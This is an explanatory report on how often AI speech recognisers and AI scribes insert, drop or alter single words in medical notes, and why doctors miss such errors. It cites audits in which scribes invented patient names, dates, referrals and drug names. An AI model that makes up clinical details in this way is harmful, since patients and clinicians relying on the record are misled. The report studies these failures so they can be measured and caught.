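Invented text appeared in the transcripts of 1.7% of the recordings of speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of the other recordings. Pauses probably explain much of the difference, since 41% of the time in the aphasia recordings contained no speech, compared with 15% in the others. The true rates were probably higher, because the researchers looked for passages that changed between two runs and would have missed invented text that was the same in both. When they retested the 187 recordings that December, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, the transcripts of 12 still contained invented text.

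They found nothing comparable in services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) has since reported the same problem in several other recognisers, using noise recordings for which the correct transcript is empty. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the recordings, Funasr-ASR for 29.3%, and a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-Audio for 35.5%.

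Newer figures for Whisper are far higher than 1.4%, mainly because they come from audio with no speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a finding that Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of such recordings. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured a rate of 86.9% on a different set and cut it to 27.3% by adjusting the network's internal signals. Zolkepli found words in the transcripts of 61.9% of 42 silent clips and 97% of 600 music clips. The rate depends heavily on the audio and on what counts as invented text. Counting a lone full stop raises the figure for the silent clips to 100%.

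Training a recogniser to write nothing when nobody is speaking can also make it drop real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malaysian version of Whisper whose developers had added recordings without speech to its training. It wrote words on only 16.7% of the silent clips, but it recovered just 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for Whisper large-v3, and wrote nothing for 58% of clips of repeated speech. Such a model could miss a patient's "no, no" in answer to a question about allergies. Zolkepli then trained Whisper on recordings without speech and on recordings of people saying the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best version wrote words on 2.4% of silent clips and recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases, but it still wrote words on 47.8% of real recordings without voices.

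This invented text is usually a phrase or a sentence rather than a single word. Missed speech is more of a concern here, because leaving out one "no" can reverse the meaning of a statement.

### Next-token probabilities and temperature

A language model writes a note one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the transcript, its instructions and the part of the note it has already written. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

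It doesn't always pick the most probable token. Usually it draws one at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance the less likely tokens get. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) describes the effect: temperatures below 1 favour the likely tokens, and temperatures above 1 favour the unlikely ones. If *p* is a token's original probability and *T* is the temperature, the new probability is

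$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a doctor has prescribed 15 mg of methotrexate once a week, and the model gives "weekly" a probability of 98% and "daily" 2%.

| Temperature | "weekly" | "daily" |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 99.96% | 0.04% |
| 1 | 98% | 2% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 12.5% |

In medical notes, a low temperature removes errors that come from randomly choosing a less likely word, but it doesn't help when the wrong word is the more likely one. If the model gave the wrong word "daily" a probability of 60%, a temperature of zero would produce the overdose every time. Output can also vary at temperature zero. When Koenecke and colleagues ran Whisper at that setting, its invented passages still changed from one run to the next.

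### How models split numbers

Language models usually split long numbers into several tokens. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) found that most of the models it compared split numbers into groups of up to three digits, while Gemini 2.5 Pro split them digit by digit. In a model that groups digits, "15", "50" and "150" can each be one token, so a single wrong token can make a written dose ten times too high. The decimal point may also be a token of its own, and a model that omits it writes "15 mg" instead of "1.5 mg".

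Nothing in this process makes a large error harder to produce than a small one. *MoMaTune* (2026) compared how strongly seven pretrained models responded to changes in different digits of a number. The first digit is worth 1,000 times as much as the fourth, but the models responded only 1.1 to 2.1 times as strongly to changes in it.

### The pull of the usual dose or phrase

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 tasks with exactly one right answer, so in principle it shouldn't matter how common the answer is. GPT-4 reversed lists of words correctly 97% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was an unlikely one. When asked to count 29 letters, it answered 30, a number that appears much more often in ordinary text.

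Language models show a similar bias toward small digits. In ordinary documents, about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9, a pattern called Benford's law. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, confirmed that a large collection of training text follows it. They gave six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families arithmetic problems whose answers used every digit equally often, and the models produced too many small digits. When an answer was wrong, the first wrong digit was even more likely to be small. In one example, they asked Llama 3.1 8B to double the last number in a list ending "1.81, 8.26", and the model took 1.81 as the last number. Disabling a small set of artificial neurons that favoured particular digits corrected some of the errors, which is fairly good evidence that the bias caused them.

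Facts from training can also interfere with a model's use of the document it is given. *MemoReason* (2026) reports that all nine models it tested did worse at extracting an answer from a text when the text contained a variant answer, six of them significantly. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), rewording the question or adding a passage of unrelated prose can change whether the model follows its training or the document.

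None of these experiments involved clinical notes, and GPT-4 is more than three years old. A current model will copy a clearly stated dose correctly nearly every time. Bias toward the usual dose probably matters most when the transcript is garbled or mentions two doses. If a patient takes 137 micrograms of levothyroxine and the transcript has "one thirty something", the model could easily guess 125, a much more common dose.

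### Experiments on negation

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six open-weight models sentences to complete, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and checked whether they gave the right answer a higher probability than a wrong one. The models were versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2. They were right 92% to 97% of the time without the negation but only 45% to 58% of the time with it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

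In at least 95% of the pairs, adding "not" moved the models' probabilities in the right direction, but often not far enough. The researchers traced the problem to the later layers of the networks, where some components raise the probability of words that usually accompany "amphibian", such as "frog", regardless of the "not". Switching off these components in Llama 3.1 raised its score from 50.5% to 67.8%.

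Newer commercial models also make this kind of error. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. For instance, a model might still answer "Madrid" when asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" In the six open models whose confidence the researchers measured, a model was more likely to repeat its original answer when it had been more confident in it.

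These questions are very artificial, and many people would also assume that "What is not the capital of Spain?" was a typing mistake and answer "Madrid". The percentages therefore don't measure how often a model drops "no" from a note. But treating an unexpected negation as a mistake would be dangerous in medicine, where "no" may be the most important word in a result.

A test on medical text found a similar weakness in a much older and smaller model. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini answered 56.3% of questions about narrative clinical guidelines correctly, but only 31.6% of those where the right answer was "No". One guideline said that adding dry needling to physical therapy "provides no added benefit" for chronic neck pain, but the model answered that it provided additional benefit.

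*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that language models' accuracy differed greatly when the same negation appeared as a prefix rather than as the word "not". A model might therefore handle "unlikely" and "not likely" differently, even though doctors use them interchangeably.

### Experiments on copying numbers

Drafting a note or a contract often means copying numbers exactly. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving 11 open-weight models lists of long decimals, such as 56745205.12641613782888039275, and asking for a short program containing every number. A number with even one wrong digit counted as missing.

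OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b copied lists of 100 numbers without a mistake in every run. Llama 3.3 70B produced a perfect copy in about two thirds of its runs. Mistral Large never did, and its programs contained only 36% of the numbers on average. With 300 numbers, no model produced a perfect copy. The best model, again gpt-oss-120b, included 74% of them on average.

Most of these failures were much larger than one wrong digit. Some programs stopped partway through the list, possibly because they had reached a length limit, and in 45% of the runs with 300 numbers, the output contained none of them. This suggests that, for a patient with a long list of medicines, a missing line may be a bigger risk than an altered dose. An ordinary note contains perhaps a dozen short numbers, so the results for shorter lists are more relevant to it. They suggest that a good model should nearly always copy the numbers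 correctly, though a weak one may not.

### What one wrong token in 100,000 means

"Nearly always" can still leave a lot of errors. Suppose that a model writes one wrong token in every 100,000 and that the errors are independent of one another. A fairly short note of 600 tokens, or about 450 words, is free of errors only if all 600 are right. The chance of at least one wrong token is therefore

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{600} \approx 0.6\%$$

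This is about one note in 167. A GP who checks sixteen drafts a day would see one roughly every two working weeks. A hospital group that produces 10,000 notes a day would file about 60 such notes daily if nobody corrected any.

The rate of one in 100,000 is only an assumption, and many wrong tokens would do no harm. Errors are also likely to cluster, because a noisy recording or an unusual patient will produce several at once. Fewer notes would then contain errors, but those notes would contain more. Rare errors are also harder to catch, because a doctor who has just read 150 correct drafts has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one.

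### Faults in the serving software

A fault in the software that runs a model can produce a wrong token even when the model itself is sound. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults that affected its Claude models in August and September 2025. One sent some requests to the wrong servers. The other two interfered with the choice of tokens.

On 25 August Anthropic introduced a faulty configuration on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, so Thai or Chinese characters showed up in the middle of English answers. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

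The third fault was harder to see. Before it draws a token, the software narrows the choice to the most probable ones, and Anthropic used an approximate method to find them faster. Different parts of the calculation also ran at different numerical precision and could rank different tokens first. As a result, the software sometimes left out the most probable token. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A workaround had hidden the underlying bug since December 2024, but engineers removed it on 26 August because they believed they had fixed the cause. The bug affected Haiku 3.5 and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

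In a medical note, a missing top token is much more dangerous than a stray Thai character, which any reader would notice. In the methotrexate example, if "weekly" were missing, the software would write "daily", even though the model had given it a probability of only 2%. Setting the temperature to zero wouldn't help, because "daily" would be the most probable token left.

Anthropic says its usual tests missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. It has since switched to an exact method for finding the top tokens and begun running quality tests continuously on the systems that customers use. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a programmer, Mike Hearn, who was surprised by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of software automatically. For a hospital or law firm,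 testing a product before buying it isn't enough, because a scribe that passed every check in July could have started dropping words in late August without any change to the model or the scribe itself.

### How a document comes to agree with its own error

Every token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. Suppose a model writes "methotrexate 15 mg once daily" near the top of a note when the correct schedule is once weekly, and later has to fill in the quantity for a four-week supply of 2.5 mg tablets. Each dose is six tablets, so the weekly schedule needs 24 tablets and the daily schedule needs 168. If the model works from its own note, it will write 168. A pharmacist who compares the dose with the quantity will find that they match, because the model derived the quantity from the incorrect dose.

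Something similar seems to have happened with a recording that Koenecke and colleagues tested. The speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper transcribed this as "Take the bread and add butter", then continued with a recipe: "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." On a second run it made the same mistake but followed it with different invented text, about sticks dipped in egg wash. Once "peanut" had become "add", the transcript read like a cooking instruction, so more cooking instructions were likely to follow.

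In 2023 Muru Zhang and colleagues named this effect "snowballing". They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions such as whether a certain number was prime. The models often began with a wrong answer and then made false claims to support it. When the researchers asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of them as wrong and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models had therefore produced claims they could identify as wrong, because those claims fitted the answer already given.

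Zicheng Lin and colleagues looked for the individual words that do this kind of damage, which they called critical tokens. They took wrong solutions to mathematics problems and had models finish each one many times from different points. After certain tokens, the models hardly ever reached the right answer. Replacing those tokens improved accuracy significantly. The critical tokens were often not the words a person would have marked as the mistake, because a word can be reasonable in itself and still lead to a wrong answer.

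Both experiments used older models. Newer ones usually work through a problem before they answer, which reduces the risk from a hasty first word, and they can sometimes correct their own mistakes. But they still write the note itself in order, from beginning to end. Haque and colleagues point out that a model can drift after an early wrong token even when it always picks the most probable continuation.

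An early error can shape everything after it, so a review that only looks for contradictions may miss it. The note with 168 tablets, for example, contains no contradictions. The GPT-4 result suggests that asking a separate question about a single claim is more likely to catch the error. For this note, the most useful question is whether the recording or the original order contains the word "weekly".

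## How often wrong words appear in transcripts and AI-drafted notes

Audits of AI-drafted notes have found errors in anywhere from a few per cent of notes to nearly all of them. Differences in what auditors count and the standards they apply explain much of this range. Any estimate for single-word errors has to rely on the closest error categories, such as wrong doses and reversed negatives. The most careful word-by-word count predates AI scribes and comes from dictation.

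### Dictated notes in 2016

When a doctor dictates a note, the recording contains the exact words that should be on the page. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) used such recordings to follow errors through 217 notes by 144 physicians at two American health systems. A speech recogniser produced the first version of each note, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own transcript of each recording, replaying it at different speeds, and compared all three versions with that transcript.

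| Version of the note | Errors | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the speech recogniser | 8,161 | 7.4 | 468 | 138 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 0.4 | 41 | 32 (14.7%) |
| Signed by the physician | 328 | 0.3 | 21 | 17 (7.8%) |

Many of the errors were single words. Rapamune, which stops the body from rejecting a transplanted kidney, became verapamil, a heart drug, at the same dose of 4 mg. A patient's age changed from 17 to 70. "There is distal biliary obstruction" became "There is no distal biliary obstruction". The recogniser dropped "PRN" ("as needed") from an order for the strong opioid oxycodone every four hours. Neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back, so the signed note had the patient taking the drug around the clock.

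The study doesn't give a total for single-word errors, because an insertion or deletion could be one word or several. The researchers also grouped negations with other short, common words, which they acknowledge may have hidden how often negations went wrong.

The counts of clinically significant errors show roughly how much each reviewer removed:

$$\text{transcriptionist: } \frac{468-41}{468} \approx 91\% \qquad \text{physician: } \frac{41-21}{41} \approx 49\%$$

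(The error rates and percentages in the paper's abstract are rounded, and calculating from them gives 92% and 46%.) These are net figures, since a reviewer can also introduce errors, and the physicians' figure is based on only 41 errors.

Physicians removed about half of the significant errors that reached them but only 27% of the others. As a result, significant errors fell from 8.9% of all errors when the notes reached the physicians to 6.4% when they signed. The share in the recogniser's version was 5.7%. Physicians were best at catching wrong medicines and doses, which fell from 15 to 6. Errors in diagnoses only fell from 21 to 18, and all 15 errors in physical examination findings remained.

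Some physicians can't have read their notes closely before signing them. When transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they left a conspicuous blank with question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. Delay may have helped errors survive, because physicians took a median of almost a day to sign a note after the transcriptionist returned it.

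The true error rates were probably somewhat higher, because when two people annotated the same sample of notes, each missed about 22% of the errors the other found.

Transcriptionists removed most of the errors, but much of this work is now done without them. Zhou, in *NLP to Improve Accuracy and Quality of Dictated Medical Documents*, reports that by the end of the project physicians at both health systems mainly dictated straight into the record and corrected the text themselves. With an AI scribe, too, the physician is usually the first person to check the text. If physicians had removed only 49% of the original 468 significant errors, about 240 would have remained, or slightly more than one per note. This estimate is crude because errors that get past a transcriptionist are presumably harder to spot than average, and because speech recognisers have improved a great deal since 2016.

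### Dictated radiology reports

Radiologists were early users of speech recognition. *The accuracy of radiology speech recognition reports* (du Toit, Hattingh and Pitcher, 2015) compared 300 reports that radiologists at a Cape Town hospital had dictated to a speech recogniser with 300 that transcriptionists had typed. Radiologists had checked all 600 before signing them, but errors remained in 25.6% of the speech-recognition reports and 9.3% of the typed ones. Clinically significant errors remained in 9.6% and 2.3%, respectively.

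Four years later, with the same software, 24.3% of the speech-recognition reports contained errors, so practice had made little difference. The radiologists' first language mattered more. The error rate was 19.5% for those whose first language was English and 27.6% for the others.

One person looked for the errors by reading the reports. This method works well for catching errors such as "severe carcinoma" for "liver carcinoma", or a breathing tube that "appears no" instead of "appears low". It is much less likely to catch a missing "no" before "intracranial haemorrhage", which du Toit and colleagues mention as a potentially serious omission. The study may therefore have missed some of the most dangerous single-word errors.

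### A census of three AI scribes

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) reports an audit of three unnamed commercial AI scribes. The team ran 142 consultations through the products and obtained 565 notes. None of the consultations involved real patients. Most were recordings or transcripts of doctors talking to simulated patients, and the team wrote 40 itself.

AI models both searched for errors and checked them. Claude Opus 5 went through every note twelve times, looking for a particular kind of error in eleven passes and for anything else in the twelfth. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each tried to refute all 5,898, with GPT-5.4 deciding when they disagreed, and 618 possible errors remained.

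At least one verified error appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3%. The products had no access to patient records and often invented a name, sex or calendar date when the conversation gave none. One note gave the name of a patient whose name was inaudible as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. The researchers also calculated the rate without invented identities and dates, because a scribe connected to a hospital's records might not need to guess them. That rate was 24.8%.

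The authors work at Composo, which develops tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, though they used none of their own products in the audit. One of them, a physician, reviewed 21 of the verified errors without knowing the models' verdicts and agreed with 20. An independent clinician agreed with all 12 in another sample. This agreement offers limited reassurance, because the two also accepted all 13 suspected errors that the models had rejected and the researchers had mixed in. They may have been inclined to accept whatever they were shown, or the models may have rejected many real errors.

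The 31.3% figure also depends on the mix of consultations, so it shouldn't be read as a rate for scribes in general. Errors appeared in 43.4% of the notes from British general practice recordings but in less than 20% of those from scenarios the team wrote.

### Single-word errors in the census

Several of the errors that Fox and colleagues describe could be repaired by changing one word or number:

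| In the consultation | In the note |
|---|---|
| Up to two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol, four times a day | 500 mg up to four times a day, half the dose |
| Ibuprofen, which the patient takes for menstrual cramps | Nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug |
| Cetraben, a moisturiser for dry skin | Cetirizine, an antihistamine |
| HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, of about 7.7% | 7.0% |
| Breast cancer in the patient's maternal grandmother | Breast cancer in the patient's mother |

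The notes also contained false denials. In one consultation the patient reported inflamed knees and the doctor found swelling and redness, but the note recorded that the patient had neither. The researchers counted 16 false denials, from four consultations.

Most of these errors look plausible. Doctors recommend both Cetraben and cetirizine for itchy skin, so a reader might miss the swap even if the note gives the reason for treatment. An HbA1c of 7.0% is a common target in diabetes, so recording that figure by mistake makes the patient's condition look better controlled than it is. But a note that gave a patient's temperature as 13.7°C instead of 37°C would make any reader suspicious.

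The drug swaps, the halved dose and the altered HbA1c all came from the two products that processed audio. The third worked from a written transcript, so it did no speech recognition. It also produced none of the false denials, although it often left out the diagnosis. This fits with speech recognition causing many single-word errors, but the products differ in other ways, so the comparison can't confirm it.

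Three of the census's categories come closest to single-word errors: wrong doses or measured values (37 findings), reversed negatives (24) and confusion of left and right (4). Together they make up 65 of the 618 findings, or about a tenth. Several search passes could find the same error, so the 618 findings represent between 265 and 529 distinct errors, depending on how one groups the duplicates. If duplicates are equally common in every category, the 65 findings represent about 28 to 56 distinct errors, or one for every 10 to 20 notes.

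This is only a rough estimate. It includes some errors longer than one word and leaves out drug swaps that the researchers filed under other headings. It also reflects the very strict standard the models applied.

Left–right errors were rare, possibly because few of the consultations depended on which side was affected. They can be much more common in other documents. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* examined summaries of reports on the removal of clots from brain arteries, and naming the wrong side of the body accounted for 44.7% of the hallucinations. The models included small, older ones such as Mistral 7B, so current products would probably do better.

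### Notes judged by the doctors who held the consultations

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports a pilot with real patients at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of their own. They rated, from 0 to 5, how much harm each kind of error could do if nobody corrected it. In 94.7% of the assessed notes, they found no error rated 4 or 5.

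The physicians at Davis had no concerns about 68% of the notes. The other 32% contained some error or omission, almost the same share as the one in three found in the census. The two studies differ mainly in their severity ratings. The census's AI models graded 77% of the verified errors as critical, partly because earlier steps had removed most of the trivial ones, while the physicians considered most of the errors in their study mild or moderate.

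The examples show how much the harm from one wrong word can vary. One note replaced "electrocardiogram" (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) with "echocardiogram" (an ultrasound scan of the heart). Another attributed a spouse's anxiety medication to the patient. The physician rated both of these errors 2 and a wrong dose in the treatment plan 4.

The physicians relied on memory and judgement and did not compare the notes with recordings. They usually assessed the notes within hours of the visit, which helps, but they couldn't report errors they didn't notice. They had also volunteered to try the scribe early, and most assessed fewer than the 20 notes they had agreed to.

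The scribe's supplier separately measured how much physicians changed in 960 notes. The physicians left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited and changed a median of 9.0% of the words. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. An unedited note may have been correct, and many of the edits were probably stylistic, since far more notes were edited than raised concerns in the assessment.

Editing figures, like word error rate, weight every word equally. They make a physician who rewrites three paragraphs for style but overlooks a missing "no" look much more diligent than one who restores that word and changes nothing else.

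### Missing details, sentence-level rates and wrong drugs

In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro (2025) tested two commercial AI scribes with scripts based on 11 real consultations. Medical residents read the doctor's part aloud and then looked for errors in the resulting notes. They found 127 errors in 44 notes, and 31 of the notes (70%) contained at least one.

Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. Incorrect statements, the category most likely to include substituted words, made up only 6% and 10%. But an omission can also be a single word, as when one note left out which ear had been examined. Biro points out that omissions are harder to notice than wrong statements, because a doctor has to remember the consultation to know what is missing.

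Elham Asgari and others counted errors by sentence. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises their study, which covered 12,999 sentences and 18 experimental set-ups. Clinicians judged 1.47% of the sentences in the notes to be hallucinated, and 44% of those hallucinations could have affected diagnosis or treatment. Fox and colleagues explain that the omission rate, 3.45%, is a share of the sentences in the transcripts, and note that the study's researchers had ties to a supplier.

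A rate of 1.47% looks tiny beside Biro's 70%, but a note contains many sentences. If a note has 30 sentences and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one sentence is hallucinated is

$$1-(1-0.0147)^{30} \approx 36\%$$

For hallucinations that could affect care, the same calculation gives about 18%. Clustering would lower both figures, but the same product can still look many times more accurate when errors are reported per sentence rather than per note.

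The clearest evidence about wrong drug names comes from Canada. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), a provincial agency gave the same two simulated recordings to every company that wanted to sell AI scribes to the province's health services, and medical professionals reviewed the notes. Of the 20 products that won approval, 12 had recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine had made up information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned, and 17 had missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test.

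A product could win approval despite these errors because accuracy counted for only 4% of the score and had no pass mark. The approved products averaged 12 out of 20 points for accuracy. HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* quotes the responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, as saying that the errors occurred during testing and not in use with doctors. That is true of these notes, but doctors could then buy the products that had made the errors.

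The tests show that wrong drug names were not confined to one or two poor products. But all 20 products were tested on the same recordings, so one drug name that was hard to make out could account for most of the failures. The result therefore doesn't mean that scribes get the drug wrong in 60% of notes. The tests also took place before the approved list came into force in April 2025, and the products have probably changed since.

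Doctors who use AI scribes with real patients also mention medicines often in their feedback, though it can't show how often errors occur. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed feedback on 50,123 consultations at a large American hospital system, of which only 467 had a written comment. Of the comments that might concern safety, 18.5% were about medicines, including misspelled names and incorrect doses. But 415 of the 470 physicians never commented, and one wrote about a third of all the comments. The data would also miss any error that a doctor corrected without commenting, such as "80 units" written for "8 units".

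### Why the rates disagree

Fox and colleagues measured how much their standard for errors affected their results. They had Claude Opus 5 judge the 1,295 possible errors in 115 of the notes twice, under different instructions. Under the strict instruction, which was used in the census, the model was to reject a possible error if the note was at all defensible or if the model was uncertain. Under the lenient one, it was to decide whether a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected, even if the problem was minor or arguable.

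| Judge | Instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 settling disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction alone multiplied the number of upheld errors by about eight and a half. With the strict instruction, changing the model nearly doubled the share of notes found to contain errors. The scribes' notes were the same throughout, so an auditor could truthfully report errors in 28% of them or in 97%.

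People also disagree about what counts as an error, so neither figure is the true rate. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in notes were real. The clinicians' agreement scored 0.24, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The standard probably matters less for wrong numbers than for most other errors. A judge can check a dose against the transcript, but whether a note should have mentioned a patient's job is a matter of opinion. Across the census, the strict panel upheld 32.2% of possible errors in doses and measured values, so a more lenient judge could at most have about tripled the count. The panel upheld only 6.1% of possible omissions, leaving much more room for an increase. In the sample of 115 notes, the share of possible errors upheld for text under the wrong heading rose from 4.3% with the strict panel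 to 88.5% with the lenient instruction.

This helps explain why omissions dominate Biro's results but make up only 23.1% of the verified errors in the census. The residents applied their own idea of what a note should contain, while the AI panel was told to excuse anything defensible. The panel also counted a fact as included if it appeared anywhere in the note, even if a doctor would have looked for it elsewhere.

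Because the error count depends on the standard used, it is also hard to tell how much drafts have improved. In 2016 the speech recogniser left an average of 2.2 clinically significant errors in each dictated note. The census found about 0.5 distinct errors per note, using the grouping that gives 265 in total. That is more than a fourfold drop, but the difference between a strict and a lenient instruction is even larger.

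### Error rates in notes written by people

Human writers also leave wrong words in medical records. An earlier study by the dictation research team found 0.45 errors per 100 words in typed notes. The signed dictated notes had 0.3, so they were at least as clean, but two people had reviewed them.

For comparison, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, examined 95,582 radiology reports that junior radiologists at a hospital in Kunming, China, had drafted and senior ones had reviewed. Of these, 4.6% still contained at least one error, such as the wrong side, a wrong word, centimetres instead of millimetres, or a conclusion that contradicted the findings. Two senior radiologists identified the errors without looking at the scans. They could catch a report that had "left" in one place and "right" in another, but not one that named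 the wrong side throughout, so the true rate was probably higher.

This 4.6% and the census's 31.3% can't be used to compare the accuracy of people and AI. The radiology reports were finished documents that a second doctor had checked, while the scribes' notes were unreviewed drafts. The auditors also looked for different errors. A fair comparison needs human and AI notes of the same consultations, judged in the same way.

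A few studies compare AI-written notes with physicians' notes. Fox and colleagues cite one by a scribe supplier, Palm and others (2025), which reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes for the same consultations. Some of the physicians' supposed hallucinations may have been things they knew but hadn't said aloud. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, reviewers scored AI-written summaries 4.52 out of 5 for correctness and physicians' summaries 4.90. For patient safety, the scores were 4.06 and 4.50.

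In the largest comparison across products that Fox and colleagues mention, eleven AI scribes and eighteen human note-takers wrote notes on five standard consultations. Thirty raters, who didn't know which notes came from AI, scored the human notes higher on every aspect of quality. All three comparisons favour people, but none included a separate count of wrong words. An AI scribe could score lower for poor organisation or missing details and still copy doses more reliably than a tired doctor.

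## Why a reader passes over a wrong word

The physicians who signed dictated notes in 2016 missed about half of the clinically significant errors that reached them. Some had clearly not read the note, but others probably read it and saw nothing wrong. Psychologists have studied both kinds of failure for decades, but mostly by testing students on sentences about everyday things such as swings and candles.

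Their findings might apply to the earlier example of the MRI scan that "showed no new lesions" if the draft of the note left out the "no". The doctor reading the draft knows the scan was clear, but a colleague who opens the record a month later doesn't.

### Short words that the eye skips

A reader's eyes jump along the line and often skip short, predictable words, which the reader can usually guess or identify from the edge of vision. Staub, Dodge and Cohen (2018), in *Failure to detect function word repetitions and omissions in reading*, tracked the eyes of 51 students reading single sentences. In correct sentences, the students' eyes landed on "the" only about half the time on a first reading. Other sentences contained an error, and the students then had to say whether anything was wrong.

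| Error | Example | Share noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated noun | "jumped off the swing swing" | 90.2% |
| Missing "the" | "jumped off swing" | 67.5% |
| Repeated "the" | "jumped off the the swing" | 45.8% |

Skipping explains only part of this. Even when the students' eyes landed on both copies of a repeated "the", they missed the error 34% of the time. When "the" was missing, looking at the words on both sides of the gap raised detection only from 64% to 71%. Staub and colleagues suggest that readers assume they saw a single "the" twice, or skipped one that was there.

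A reader who misses such an error probably has no sense that anything is wrong. In *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?*, Huang and Staub reviewed several eye-tracking studies from their laboratory and found that when readers overlooked an error, their eye movements generally showed no sign that they had registered it.

A missing "no" is in one respect harder to spot than a missing "the", because "showed new lesions" is grammatical and "jumped off swing" is not. The students also knew they would be asked about errors. But "no" affects the meaning, so a doctor reading for the result presumably pays it more attention than a student pays to "the". The 67.5% is therefore a poor guide to how often doctors would notice a missing "no", and it may well be too high.

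### Readers who restore the intended sentence

People often understand a damaged sentence as the writer meant it. Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, argue that readers weigh how likely each possible message is against how easily an error could have turned it into the words on the page:

$$P(\text{intended} \mid \text{read}) \propto P(\text{intended}) \times P(\text{intended} \rightarrow \text{read})$$

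This is essentially the calculation a speech recogniser makes when it chooses between "fifteen" and "fifty". To test whether people do something similar, the researchers showed them odd sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and asked whether the daughter received anything. Anyone who answered yes had mentally put back the missing "to".

*Language processing over a noisy channel* (Gibson, 2016) reports that people took an implausible sentence literally 93.4% of the time when a sensible reading required two changes, as in "The ball kicked the girl", but only 56.1% of the time when it required one. When that one change was restoring a missing word, the rate of literal readings fell to 46.0%, so people repaired the sentence more often than not. The rate was 66.1% when the change was removing an extra word.

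In *Rational Sentence Interpretation in Mandarin Chinese*, Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in written and spoken Mandarin. According to *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference*, researchers still disagree about whether people misunderstand these sentences or understand them but answer the question incorrectly.

The formula gives different results for the doctor and the colleague. Suppose the software loses one "no" in a thousand. Before reading the sentence, the doctor is 99.99% sure the scan was clear, while the colleague would guess 80% from experience with similar patients.

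| Reader | Clear scan, "no" lost | New lesions, as written | Probability that "no" is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.9999 × 0.001 ≈ 0.001 | 0.0001 | 91% |
| Colleague | 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008 | 0.2 | 0.4% |

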